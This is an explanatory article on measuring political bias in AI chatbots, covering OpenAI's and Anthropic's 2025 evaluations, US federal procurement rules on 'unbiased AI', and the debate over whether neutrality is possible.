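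The ratings also can't reveal assumptions that both parties share. An answer that takes a market economy or a large army for granted might seem neutral to Democrats and Republicans, but a socialist or a pacifist would see it as political. The ratings also leave out views from outside the United States. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* points out that conservatives in most other English-speaking countries accept publicly funded healthcare, so an answer that supports it could seem left-wing in Houston but moderate in London.

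### The tests from OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies published their own tests in late 2025. They used AI models as graders, which is much cheaper than surveying thousands of people. The designs come from OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025):

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, with 100 topics in five versions from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged" | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with requests from opposing sides |
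| Signs of bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering one side, refusing without good reason | Mainly, giving one side better help than the other |
| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Scale | 0 to 1, lower is better | Percentage, higher is better |

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Emotionally charged prompts produced the most bias, liberal ones more than conservative ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so the scale can show that one model did better than another but has no clear point at which a model counts as neutral.

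OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. If only 0.1% of responses were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of those political responses showed signs of bias.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, also criticized the definition, arguing that OpenAI's paper does not match the company's talk of objectivity. Several of OpenAI's five signs do concern how a chatbot treats the user more than whether its claims are true. A chatbot could present a false claim politely, without giving an opinion of its own, and still avoid most of them.

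Anthropic compared its models with those of other companies:

| Model | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledge opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not among the highest |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not among the highest |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

A model can get a high even-handedness score by writing equally persuasive essays for each side. This is why Claude Opus 4.1 could score 95% although fewer than half of its answers acknowledged an opposing view. The test is more useful for people who want help making a case than for those who ask a single question and expect a balanced answer.

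The comparison between companies was not quite fair, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without theirs. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed. Small gaps between the leading models therefore mean little, but Llama's much lower score is harder to dismiss.

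Claude also graded its own answers. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude was stricter than GPT-5 when both sides got help but one side's answer was clearer or more persuasive. Agreement between graders doesn't show that they would agree with the public. Hall said in 2025 that AI could not yet accurately predict people's perceptions of slant. Companies could check the grades by having Democrats and Republicans rate some of the same pairs.

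### Federal rules for purchased models

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Because this part of the rule includes the word "intentionally", a poor score on a slant test would not by itself prove that a developer had broken it. A model might lean left because of its training data without anyone having planned it. The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an "ideological dogma", and supporters of DEI policies could reasonably say that the order's definition of neutrality favors one side.

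The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. Sellers must provide user guides, a channel for complaints, and documents about the model and its acceptable uses. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. The memo sets no passing score. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

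The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, first strengthened its wording and then softened it. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the principles, and its June draft required them to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes technology companies' objections to the principles and other parts of the draft.

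The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

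The Pentagon followed the order more closely. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory and gives purchasing staff template contract language they can adapt to each purchase. A company could therefore face different wording from different federal buyers, and none of these documents specifies how much slant is acceptable.

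### Whether a chatbot can be neutral

Critics of neutrality argue that every standard favours some views over others. Someone has to decide which questions are open, which positions to consider and where the middle is. A chatbot that gives equal space to the two main American parties treats other views as less important. Hall warns that a neutral stance can favour the status quo. Even a fixed standard can become partisan as parties change their positions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* gives the example of opposing the annexation of Greenland, which most conservatives would have done until recently but which can now look left-wing.

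The researcher Ceren Budak says in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that developers' decisions can also introduce biases beyond partisan politics. She wants companies to make their value systems clear so that people know what they are using.

The main reply is that evaluators can compare answers without knowing where the true middle is. If a chatbot writes three detailed paragraphs for one healthcare plan and a few bullet points for its rival, the treatment is unequal whichever plan is better. A person who wants to abolish the death penalty can recognise that Google's neutral answer on the subject presented both sides' strongest arguments, while Alibaba's gave only one side.

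This reply is convincing once people agree that a question has two reasonable sides, but it doesn't help them decide which questions do. If a user asks for equally strong cases for and against vaccination, equal treatment could mislead people about the evidence. The federal principles of truthfulness and neutrality can conflict here. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* cites research from 2024 in which training only for truthfulness still produced a modest left-leaning tendency. This does not show that the left is more often right, because the result depends on which facts the training covers.

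Hall suggests that companies decide which values are non-negotiable and remain neutral on the rest. Another possibility is to offer several chatbots with different political views. He writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that this could become healthy competition or a media system controlled by billionaires. People might also choose a chatbot that only confirms what they already believe.

Narrow claims are more practical for evaluators than broad ones. "This model gave Democratic and Republican healthcare plans equally detailed support" is easier to test than "this model is neutral". Röttger and colleagues likewise recommend limiting conclusions to the setting tested and checking whether they hold when the wording changes. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so critics who think it chose the wrong opposing sides can rerun the test with their own.
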